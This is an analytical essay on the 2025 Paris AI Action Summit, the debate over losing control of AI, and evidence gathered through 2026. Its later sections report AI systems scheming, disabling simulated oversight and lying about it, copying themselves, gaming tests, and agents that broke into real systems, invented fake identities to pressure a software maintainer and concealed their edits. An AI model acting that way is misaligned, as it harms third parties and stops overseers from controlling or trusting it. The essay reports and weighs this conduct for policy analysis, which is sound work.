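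The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), a new organisation that Russell helps to run, held its first conference on 6 and 7 February at the Paris headquarters of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa among the speakers. Extinction was only one of their subjects. *What happened at the Paris AI Summit*, a set of slides by Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist who attended, reports that Stiglitz talked about inequality and Ressa about lies spreading online.

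Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, spoke there about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people in every field. He is president of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. According to Knott's notes, he told the audience that "the danger is not conscious AI or evil AI, it's competent AI". This answers Fei-Fei Li's argument that chatbots have no intentions or consciousness, though he may not have had her in mind. Like Li, Tegmark admired the Food and Drug Administration, but he drew a stricter lesson from it, saying that drug companies don't tell the regulator that next year's release is inevitable.

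The conference closed with a ten-point call to action. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that took part, noted in *IASEAI '25* (2025) that most attendees were already committed to AI safety, and warned that they also had to talk to people who doubted the need for regulation.

Also on 6 February, Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report at the École normale supérieure. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*, he said there was steadily more proof of risks such as biological attacks and cyber attacks. In the longer term, he feared losing control of AI systems that might be driven by "their own will to survive". He was most scared that humanity could disappear within ten years. He asked for heavier international regulation and more money for safety research, and said, "Without government intervention, I don't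 know how we're going to get through this."

Bengio was speaking for himself here, not for the report. His phrase "will to survive" was unfortunate for this audience because it suggests the conscious machine that Li called fiction. Tegmark's "competent AI" was the better description.

### The leaked draft

In the week before the summit, an AI policy newsletter published a 30 January draft of the final statement, with reactions from experts (Transformer's *Leaked*). Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's AI Safety Institute, said it "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". An anonymous AI governance expert said the text would be "inexcusably derelict" unless governments at least said they would prepare for companies being able to build AGI in the next few years.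 Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit, called the planned energy observatory an important step forward but wanted stronger international efforts against large-scale risks.

Russell was the harshest, calling the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude" (quoted in Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*). Negligence means failing in a duty, and someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched will not accept that governments had a duty to mention it. But part of the charge doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. At Seoul nine months earlier, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which frontier AI would pose severe risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit. The draft did not mention these thresholds, though governments could have reported on that work even if they thought the thresholds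 were a long way off.

The complaints made no visible difference. Governments adopted the same safety paragraph that had appeared in the leaked draft. Bradley correctly predicted that the Trump administration would not want to sign such a text, and he thought Britain should then consider refusing too.

The Future of Life Institute called on countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Tegmark later said that the statement's weakness had "led countries not to sign" (Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*). This partly fits Britain's explanation, which mentioned national security, but it doesn't fit the American refusal, since the American delegation had reportedly asked for existential risk to be left out. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, the blogger thezvi complained that the United States had demanded the omissions that made the text so bad, then refused to sign for other reasons.

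Tegmark also said the declaration ignored a scientific and political consensus, reached at Bletchley, about the risks of AI smarter than humans. He overstated what governments had agreed there. They had accepted that frontier AI might do catastrophic harm, including through problems of control, but they had not reached a consensus about superhuman machines. A comparison by the researcher Stephen Casper, quoted by thezvi, was fairer. He asked people to imagine the 2015 Paris climate summit renamed the "Energy Action Summit", with fossil fuel companies invited and an agreement that didn't mention climate change.

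People with other worries were also disappointed. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, told Davies that the text did not adequately address real-world harms. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said the signatories had "just committed to talking more" about fundamental rights.

### "Asteroid denial" and a "missed opportunity"

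As the summit opened, Tegmark compared it to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which politicians and broadcasters dismiss the threat of a comet that goes on to destroy the planet. He told the Guardian that governments had done promising work at Bletchley, but that now "asteroid denial is back in full swing" (Milmo (2025), in *'Engine of inequality'*). He expected the asteroid to hit "somewhere between one and five years from now", based on what industry figures were saying.

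The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Astronomers can calculate a comet's path, and nobody competent in the film doubts the calculation, but in February 2025 nobody could calculate when AGI would arrive or whether people would be able to control it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar date, perhaps five years away, and agreed that AGI carried "inherent risk". But he thought the best minds would get it right, given enough time and care, so anyone who believed him could accept the date without expecting a catastrophe.

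As the summit ended, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a statement on the company's website. He thanked the French government but called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wrote that AI systems would come to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to concentrate on keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, on the upheaval in jobs, and on security risks, including terrorists using AI to make weapons and AI systems acting dangerously on their own. He also wanted governments to make companies be open about their safety plans, which was close to Bouverot's wish for firms to publish how well they met common standards.

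Amodei and Tegmark both thought the summit had ignored the danger, but they disagreed about how to respond. Amodei's first request was that democracies win the AI race. Tegmark had told the IASEAI conference that a race between the US and China to build AGI was a "suicide race", and that both countries should prevent anyone from building it.

In an interview with the podcast Hard Fork, which Reece (2025) quotes, Amodei warned public officials and company leaders that in 2026 and 2027 people would look back at their words. "I think at that conference, some people are going to look like fools," he said. This was a good way to put the risk to a politician, and because Amodei named the years, people could check his own forecast too.

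According to Axios, Bengio wrote on X that science shows AI poses major risks soon enough that world leaders need to take them much more seriously, and that "the summit missed this opportunity".

### The commentators

Kevin Roose of the New York Times reported in *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025) that Bouverot, in her opening remarks, had criticised the "exaggerated fears" of people focused on AI safety. She is therefore probably the source of the "exaggerated anxieties" that Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet quoted in their RUSI commentary without naming a speaker. Roose's report is also the clearest sign that she was talking about safety researchers as well as a public that found AI mysterious.

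Campos and Touzet feared an "AI safety winter", in which research and government interest would both dry up. They still found hope in the technical work presented at side events and in the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also thought Britain and the EU might become a joint bloc for managing AI risks, partly because they interpreted Britain's refusal to sign as a possible defence of the Bletchley agenda. That reading is generous, since the refusal also kept Britain in line with Washington.

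Shakeel Hashim's commentary in Transformer was much angrier. Hashim thought Bouverot's dismissal of existential risks as science fiction had "set the tone" for a summit that celebrated French industry. Hashim also thought governments had "perhaps two years" before the first AGI systems. Bouverot's recorded words were more careful than Hashim's description, because she had applied the phrase to the mood around Bletchley and had said there was no evidence "today".

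Wildeford, a professional forecaster, was the most balanced of the critics. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford wrote that France was "dangerously wrong" to dismiss the safety report and would come to regret it, and that nobody seemed to care about Mistral's missing safety framework. But Wildeford also welcomed French investment in AI, since it could give the United States a worthy democratic competitor, and called Current AI "clearly a good thing". Wildeford expected the mood to change again by 2026, because it had changed in every recent year, though many people were concluding that worries about safety were finished.

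### The argument from precedent

In reply to the phrase "science fiction," Tegmark told the news agency AFP that six years earlier many people had thought mastering language as well as GPT-4 does was science fiction, "and then it happened" (The News International).

This is a good answer to anyone who argues that a scenario won't happen because it sounds like science fiction, since one counterexample is enough to disprove that rule. Calling something science fiction describes how strange it seems, and things stop seeming strange once people use them every day. To reject the extinction scenario, a critic has to say which step in it fails, and others can then test or debate that claim. Perhaps companies will not manage to build such capable systems, or the systems will reliably do what their makers intend, or people will always be able to stop them.

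But the example doesn't show that extinction is likely, or even that AGI is. Many confident predictions about AI have failed, including the 1965 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Tegmark chose his example knowing it had succeeded. Judging how much weight the label "science fiction" deserves would require a list of everything people had called science fiction, made before anyone knew the results, and nobody in Paris had one.

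GPT-4 shows that AI can gain an ability sooner than many people expect. But Tegmark went on to say that the world was closer to building AGI than to working out how to control it, and the history of language models does little to support the claim about control. A sceptic could even use GPT-4 against him, because no catastrophe followed its release.

The example is most useful for thinking about timing. Governments need years to write rules and set up institutions. If many people can be badly wrong about what AI will do in six years, a government that waits until the danger feels real may not have time to prepare. Whether it should act early also depends on how burdensome the rules would be.

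### Scientists who disagreed

While Russell's association met at the OECD, another conference was under way at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Bouverot told a packed lecture theatre there that science can help people "think through this revolution", according to Kuwait Times' *Scientists conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris*. Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher and, like Russell, a Berkeley professor, gave the opening speech.

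According to Jordan, Sam Altman and Elon Musk planned to take all human knowledge for free, spend trillions of dollars turning it into a super-AGI and so save humanity. "This is nonsense!" he said (HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*). He called it the "Silicon Valley Fever Dream" and warned that the race to build the biggest language model "is going to ruin us". He thought AI would not uncover the secret of human intelligence "for now". He wished people had kept saying "machine learning", which he thought would have kept the conversation sober. He wanted researchers to work with economists on systems that help groups of people trade and cooperate.

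Other speakers were just as sceptical. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that training AI on text alone would never produce human-level intelligence. He argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than the largest language models have read. He advised anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models. Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen said that language models lack understanding and any notion of truth or intention. Eric Xing, who heads an AI university in Abu Dhabi, said people should not treat them as thinking entities.

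Hashim's subtitle, "Experts are sounding the alarm — but governments simply won't listen", is too simple, because a French minister who listened to Jordan and LeCun was also listening to distinguished experts. The dispute also wasn't just between industry and academia, since most of the sceptics on the platform were professors.

However, these scientists mainly doubted that language models would lead to AGI soon, which is different from saying that AGI would be harmless. Jordan called a promise to save humanity "nonsense", so he was attacking the utopian half of the hype. LeCun's argument implies a delay while researchers find a better method, and he said future systems would need, among other things, to be controllable and "safe by design". Schölkopf and Xing came closest to Li's position, and Tegmark's point about competent AI is also a reply to them.

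Jordan's complaint that the industry has no vision of what AI is for doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves. Later progress has undercut the doubts about speed. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues wrote in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (July 2026) that frontier capabilities had "advanced rapidly" since the start of 2025.

### The argument from motive

Several critics thought France took its view of risk because it suited French industry. Miotti said before the summit that the organisers seemed to be turning it into a French industry fair. Transformer pointed to Cédric O, who had been Macron's digital minister before he co-founded Mistral. Thezvi wrote that the industry had completely captured the French government.

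This plausibly explains why Macron promoted Mistral so hard and gave the safety report so little room, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. An official who owned shares in every French AI company might still be right that AI systems will never escape human control. When a manufacturer profits from a drug, we judge the drug by its trial results, and perhaps ask for a second trial that someone else has paid for. Motive matters most when we have to take somebody's word for something. We didn't have to take Bouverot's word that there was no evidence, because anyone could check the published experiments.

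The same accusation of self-interest can be made against those who warn of catastrophic risk. Vance said that when "a massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whom the rules would benefit. French officials had long suspected the big American laboratories of wanting rules that only they could afford. LeCun told the Polytechnique audience not to believe what "people with financial interests" said about AGI, though HEC Paris noted that Meta had its own bets, including one on AI glasses. Amodei called for closer control of the AI chip supply on security grounds, but this would also tend to hold back his company's Chinese competitors.

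thezvi replied to Vance that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all strongly opposed every relevant regulation, in private as well as in public. Outsiders can't verify the private part, but Wildeford also found that large technology companies generally lobby against rules. Roose thought the industry was learning that policymakers get excited about AI more easily "if they're not worried it's going to kill them". If he was right, the companies' commercial interest in early 2025 lay in reassuring governments, which makes Amodei's warning a little more credible than it would otherwise be. Bengio and Russell, who were professors and not heads of AI companies, had less to gain either way.

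Both Amodei's warnings about AI and Macron's reassurance had motives behind them, but a motive doesn't show that a claim is false. If it did, we would have to reject both the claim that AI is dangerous and the claim that it is safe, which would be a contradiction.

### What did the critics want instead?

The most detailed list of demands came from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), which it published on 6 February after sending the French an earlier version in November. It asked for:

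- a session in which independent experts would discuss how likely loss of control is and how to reduce the risk
- a live demonstration of a dangerous ability, such as persuading voters
- a joint test of an advanced model by the safety institutes of two countries
- a commitment by leading companies to let outsiders verify their systems
- "red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives people, helps to develop weapons or carries out cyber attacks.

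The first three would have required very little of France. A discussion between Bengio and Jordan about loss of control would have suited a summit that claimed to prefer science to science fiction, and it would not have forced the organisers to take a side. The institute also asked France to support a foundation for public-interest AI, so it was not hostile to the rest of the programme. France launched one, but it had been planning to do so anyway.

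Tegmark personally wanted far more. He told AFP that anyone who wants to build a nuclear reactor outside Paris must first convince government-appointed experts that it is safe and that they won't lose control of it, and he wanted the same rule for AI. Engineers know how to make that case for a reactor, but methods for managing AI risk were still at an early stage, so a strict version of the rule would probably have stopped companies from building the most powerful models. Tegmark would not have minded, since he wanted to prevent AGI, but a government adopting the rule should understand that it would probably have this effect.

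The proposal with the widest support was to split the summits into two tracks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), which Bengio co-wrote, proposed this a week before the Paris meeting. A small group of countries and companies with the most advanced AI would discuss how to govern it, while a much larger group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The Future of Life Institute recommended the same division. So did Campos and Touzet, who suggested creating a new forum if the split failed. Their example was the 1955 Geneva conference on the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where governments shared technical knowledge at the height of the Cold War and began to discuss nuclear safety.

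Two tracks would have ended the competition for time, but they would have left most countries without a say in the meeting about catastrophe, even though a catastrophe would affect them too. The plan also relied on the United States and China talking to each other. In Paris, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying said that tension between the two was hampering work on safety. On the same panel, she thanked Bengio for his report and said that it was "very, very long" and that she had not finished it (Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*).

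Governments have not adopted the two tracks. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues were still arguing for them, and found that the summit series continued to depend on informal arrangements and the host's preferred agenda. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for no more summits, but India held one in 2026 and there are hosts for further meetings up to 2028.

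Researchers made more progress than governments. In May 2025 Tegmark, Bengio and employees of leading AI companies produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, and Tegmark announced that "the gloom from Paris has gone" (*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*). He was rather optimistic, since an agreement among scientists about what to study doesn't oblige anyone who builds AI to do anything.

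The United Nations has since provided some of what the critics found lacking in Paris. It opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. It also set up a scientific panel of 40 experts from 37 countries. The panel's preliminary report, which Bengio co-chaired, found that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (Mila). The critics can't take much credit for either, because the UN was already planning both and even the leaked draft had mentioned them.

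Russell's association returned to Paris in February 2026, this time with UNESCO as its partner. Russell said AI systems' behaviour and test results were "flashing warning signals" that should move policymakers to act, and he discussed AI agents that escape human control or plot to do so (The Star's *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026)).

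## What evidence of loss of control was there in February 2025, and what has appeared since?

Before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot said there was no evidence of AI escaping human control, and no AI system had done so. But researchers had already seen some of the behaviour an escape would require, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems and tried to deceive real people. None of these agents escaped the control of the people running them, and nothing they did shows that extinction is likely.

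### Four claims

Arguments about losing control of AI often run together four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Current AI systems can escape human control.
- Current AI systems show some of the necessary behaviour in tests.
- Future AI systems may escape human control.
- An escape could cause human extinction.

One well-documented case would be enough to show that current systems can escape human control. Tests can show that a system deceives people or gets around restrictions, even if it is far too weak to escape. Tests of today's models can also make forecasts about future systems more or less plausible, but they cannot prove them. A claim about extinction needs a further argument about what an uncontrolled system would do and whether people could survive it.

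### What the January 2025 safety report found

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and other contributors, supported Bouverot's view of the AI that existed then. It stated that current systems were "not capable of undermining human control" and that experts agreed on this.

Experts disagreed about whether people would lose control of AI in the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest chance of happening but was serious enough to deserve attention. Much of this depended on how fast AI would improve. The contributors thought AI probably wouldn't gain the necessary abilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out.

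The contributors listed ten abilities that might, in some combination, let an AI system undermine human control. These included making and carrying out plans alone, deceiving people, copying itself and attacking other computers. They defined each ability by what a system does, so Fei-Fei Li's point about consciousness did not affect the list.

AI systems had recently begun to show rudimentary versions of some of these abilities. For example, a research organisation tested o1, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it had "the basic capabilities needed to do simple" scheming, which here means achieving a goal by evading human oversight.

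An AI system with these abilities would not necessarily use them against people, so the contributors also discussed what might lead it to do so. Someone could tell it to, or people could mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour during training. In one study, people with little time rated a system's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from correct rewards. Researchers trained a simple AI to pick up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location.

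Some researchers had also used mathematics to support the argument that a capable system with the wrong goal has a reason to avoid human control. But the contributors warned that some of the key mathematical models rest on the false assumption that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. They also rely on the idea of an AI's "goals", which researchers cannot yet observe directly. Researchers can use the mathematics to explain why a badly trained system might resist control, but not to estimate how often training will produce one.

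The report offered the least evidence on extinction. Some researchers argued that AI could threaten humans as humans have threatened other species, but they had described only "in broad strokes" how this would happen. The contributors mentioned computer viruses as a counterexample, since these have spread almost irreversibly for decades without bringing down the internet. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had also noted that even an irreversible loss of control over some systems is "not necessarily catastrophic".

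### The laboratory evidence and its weaknesses

By the end of 2024, researchers had published experiments in which leading AI models misled the people testing or training them, and sometimes acted to avoid being shut down or changed. Sceptics had several good reasons to interpret these results cautiously.

Researchers had contrived scenarios in which deception would help the model, and such situations may be rare in ordinary use. The January report acknowledged that researchers had relied mainly on artificial settings to study one of the most worrying problems, AI that only appears to share its developers' aims. Language models also learn from huge amounts of text, including stories about rebellious machines, so a model in a scenario like this might just be continuing a familiar plot. A model that disables a monitor for that reason has still disabled it, though the reason would matter for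 predicting how often this happens.

In some experiments, the researchers also gave the model a goal and told it to achieve it "at all costs". The model then switched off a simulated oversight system and made false statements about what it had done. This looks more like taking an instruction too literally than like rebellion. But people often give careless instructions, so a safe system would have to recognise unstated limits.

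In some of the experiments, models misbehaved in only a small share of runs. Even one failure in 10,000 would mean hundreds of failures a day for a product that runs millions of times daily. However, an AI system would probably need to get many steps right in a row to escape, so occasional misbehaviour would not be enough.

These objections show that the evidence was weak, but there was some. So Bouverot was right if she meant only that no AI system had escaped, but wrong if she meant that nothing suggested one ever could. She could accurately have said that the evidence was preliminary and that experts disagreed about it, which would also have suited her wish to start from the scientific consensus.

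### What changed by early 2026

By February 2026, the experts' overall conclusion was much the same. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would let them escape control. AI agents still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting computers. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model had copied what it was told was its own code to a new server. Experts still disagreed about whether extinction was plausible.

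The new report defined loss of control slightly differently, as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It also gave more weight to where people use an AI system, what it can access and what it is allowed to do. A fairly capable system with no internet connection may be less dangerous than a weaker one that runs part of a power grid.

Bengio and colleagues also found that testing had become less reliable. Models now regularly recognised when they were in a test, and had become better at finding loopholes that let them score highly without doing the task. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, evaluators learn little about how it will behave elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret, since a model may do things in an obvious simulation that it would not do in real life.

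An earlier assessment by Anthropic was fairly reassuring. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined the models the company had on the market in the summer of 2025 and concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of these models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic was judging its own products, though METR also reviewed the work independently.

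These judgements soon went out of date because AI kept improving. The February report estimated that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was reporting that the length was doubling every few months on its cybersecurity tasks, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

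Researchers' advice also became more specific. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the agreement that Max Tegmark had welcomed after Paris, described growing evidence of abilities that could undermine human control, but said they were still insufficient for an escape. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommended tracking early warning signs, such as AI systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown, and continuously monitoring models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It also noted that people could lose control of AI by deliberately releasing systems that act very independently, even if those systems never fought their operators.

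### Attacks by agents that thought they were in a simulation

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had attacked real organisations. We can learn much more from some cases than from others, because some of the agents had been given false information about where they were.

OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed Hugging Face's computer systems during testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. A fourth case, from January 2026, came to light in August.

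In these tests, the agents had to attack a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models were also running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal in such tests. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other people, and Anthropic notified everyone affected.

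The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the cause was "not a model deciding to break out". This seems right, because an agent that attacks a target after its operators say it is for practice is doing its job. Most of the blame belongs to the people who connected it to the internet. The incidents are good evidence that companies make mistakes with dangerous software, but they do little to show that the software ignores its limits.

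They also appear to have been rare. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. The search may have missed some, however, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged, and Anthropic's original search in July had missed one of the four incidents.

### The attack on a software project

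The most serious incident took place at UK AISI in late July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the challenge and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

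In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another case, an agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

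The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alarm, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI was careful not to call this an escape, since the agents had permission to use the internet and none tried to break out of their secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. But AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world".

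According to AISI, the agent kept looking for ways to finish a very hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led it to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond the task. Nobody had told it either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) stresses the same unusual conditions, with internet access on and safeguards off, but the company still called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It counted unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, so the objection that such behaviour is very rare does not apply to this model in this test. GPT-5.6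 Sol took such actions in only one of its 35 runs.

It is still unclear whether the model had identified its targets as real. At one point, its written reasoning about GitHub, the website that hosts the project, included the sentence "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But the model seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

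AISI's researchers investigated by recreating the incident in simulations that could not affect anyone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often did not consider possible harm at all. They called this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning that wrongly concludes that a convenient plan is acceptable. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed the same problems to a lesser degree.

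Mythos 5's outputs also described real people as simulated, so such descriptions do not show that a model would behave better in real life. This weakens the old objection that bad behaviour in a contrived scenario isn't really wrong if the model treats the scenario as a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommended treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, even when the model's output identifies them as simulations. They also warned that invalid excuses could mislead the monitoring programs that companies use to watch their agents.

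### Misbehaviour during ordinary tasks

AISI and Anthropic had both asked their agents to hack something, so it is perhaps unsurprising that some of them hacked the wrong target. The less dramatic cases, from ordinary work, are in some ways better evidence.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour:

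- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get round limits on the tool it used for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than its earlier cybersecurity incidents.

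The tasks included searching the web, collecting data and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company thought clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but accepted that people give AI ambiguous tasks every day. It turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

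The Australian case was similar, but the agent got further. In June 2026, OpenAI's research team asked one of its agents to research public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried several techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It opened both public and non-public files. The site holds non-sensitive information, and by late September investigators had found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal data.

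OpenAI confirmed the breach but said it had learned of it only in August, while reviewing "misaligned model activity". It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a general mailbox. OpenAI classified the breach as misaligned activity, but that doesn't explain why the agent did it. The most likely explanation is again persistence, since the agent was looking for figures on medicine spending and the website had them.

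Nobody had designed this situation to tempt the agent, told it to succeed at all costs or asked it to practise hacking, so the objections to the 2024 laboratory experiments hardly apply here. The harm was small, but the company took about two months to notice that its agent had broken into a government website.

### Which claims are now established?

Nobody has shown that a current AI system can escape human control in Bengio's strict sense. AISI ended its runs as soon as it noticed the problem, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's agent kept working against the company's wishes. Under the British government's looser definition, which covers any system that acts on its own against our intentions, people have already lost control of AI several times. The Australian case is somewhere in between, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any moment but didn't know it needed to.

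It is now well established that AI systems show some of the behaviour an escape would require. AISI announced in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Outside simulations, agents have also deceived people and got round restrictions without anyone telling them to. There is still no comparable evidence from outside the laboratory for some of the most important behaviour, such as an AI copying itself to avoid shutdown, fighting off people trying to stop it, or following a secret plan for months.

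The evidence that future systems may escape is considerably stronger than it was in February 2025, though the question is still open. Agents have become more capable, and the incidents show that a capable agent may ignore limits its operators took for granted. More reassuringly, AISI tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. In its simulations of the July incident, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models, though the researchers suspected that this was partly because it recognised the test. However, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked unrelated software projects in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. An official could still reasonably say that an escape is unlikely, but not that there is no evidence of the risk.

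None of these incidents shows that extinction is likely. The agents were trying to complete limited tasks people had given them, and as far as anyone knows they did not carry on afterwards. To wipe out humanity, an AI system would have to keep going after people had noticed it, hold on to its computers while governments tried to cut it off, and have some way of killing almost everyone. No agent in 2026 came close to doing any of this, so the incidents are very little evidence of whether a more capable one could, and the lack of serious harm does not prove that extinction is impossible.

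## Should AI policy wait for evidence of harm?

The incidents of 2026 made loss of control harder to dismiss, but nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, so governments still have to decide how much to do before they find out. Whether they should wait for more evidence depends on the measure. A rule that makes companies report what they know about their own models is fairly cheap and produces some of the missing evidence, so there is little reason to delay it. An expensive restriction, such as a limit on how powerful a model may be, is harder to justify, because the case for it depends on how likely the danger is and whether a warning would come in time, and nobody can measure either reliably. Fei-Fei Li's later work in California came close to this position, despite her slogan "science, not science fiction".

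### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI sometimes improves suddenly, while researchers need time to find out what a new system can do and whom it harms. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in AI's abilities may leave society unprepared or even make it impossible to reduce the risk.

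The contributors thought that early warning systems might make the choice easier. Under some of these systems, new evidence of a risk triggers particular safeguards. Others reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring a developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it, so a company would have to hold a model back when nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that a government that acts too early can entrench measures that don't work. They also described the evidence as uneven. Evidence of harm from AI-generated media, for example, is now robust, but for risks that depend on future abilities, researchers have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. Waiting for evidence of harm therefore means disregarding most of what researchers know about the most capable AI.

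### Why the evidence may be lopsided

In the month of the Paris summit, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued against requiring regulation to meet a high standard of evidence. Its targets included Gavin Newsom and a group of seventeen researchers. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the Californian bill that Li opposed, he said that California's approach must be based on "empirical evidence and science". The researchers, who included Li, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, wrote in 2024 that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

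Casper and his co-authors were not against evidence. They argued that what researchers have found so far is a biased sample of the dangers, for several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
- Some harms are hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still describe them in subtly biased ways.
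- A system can work well until its first disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.
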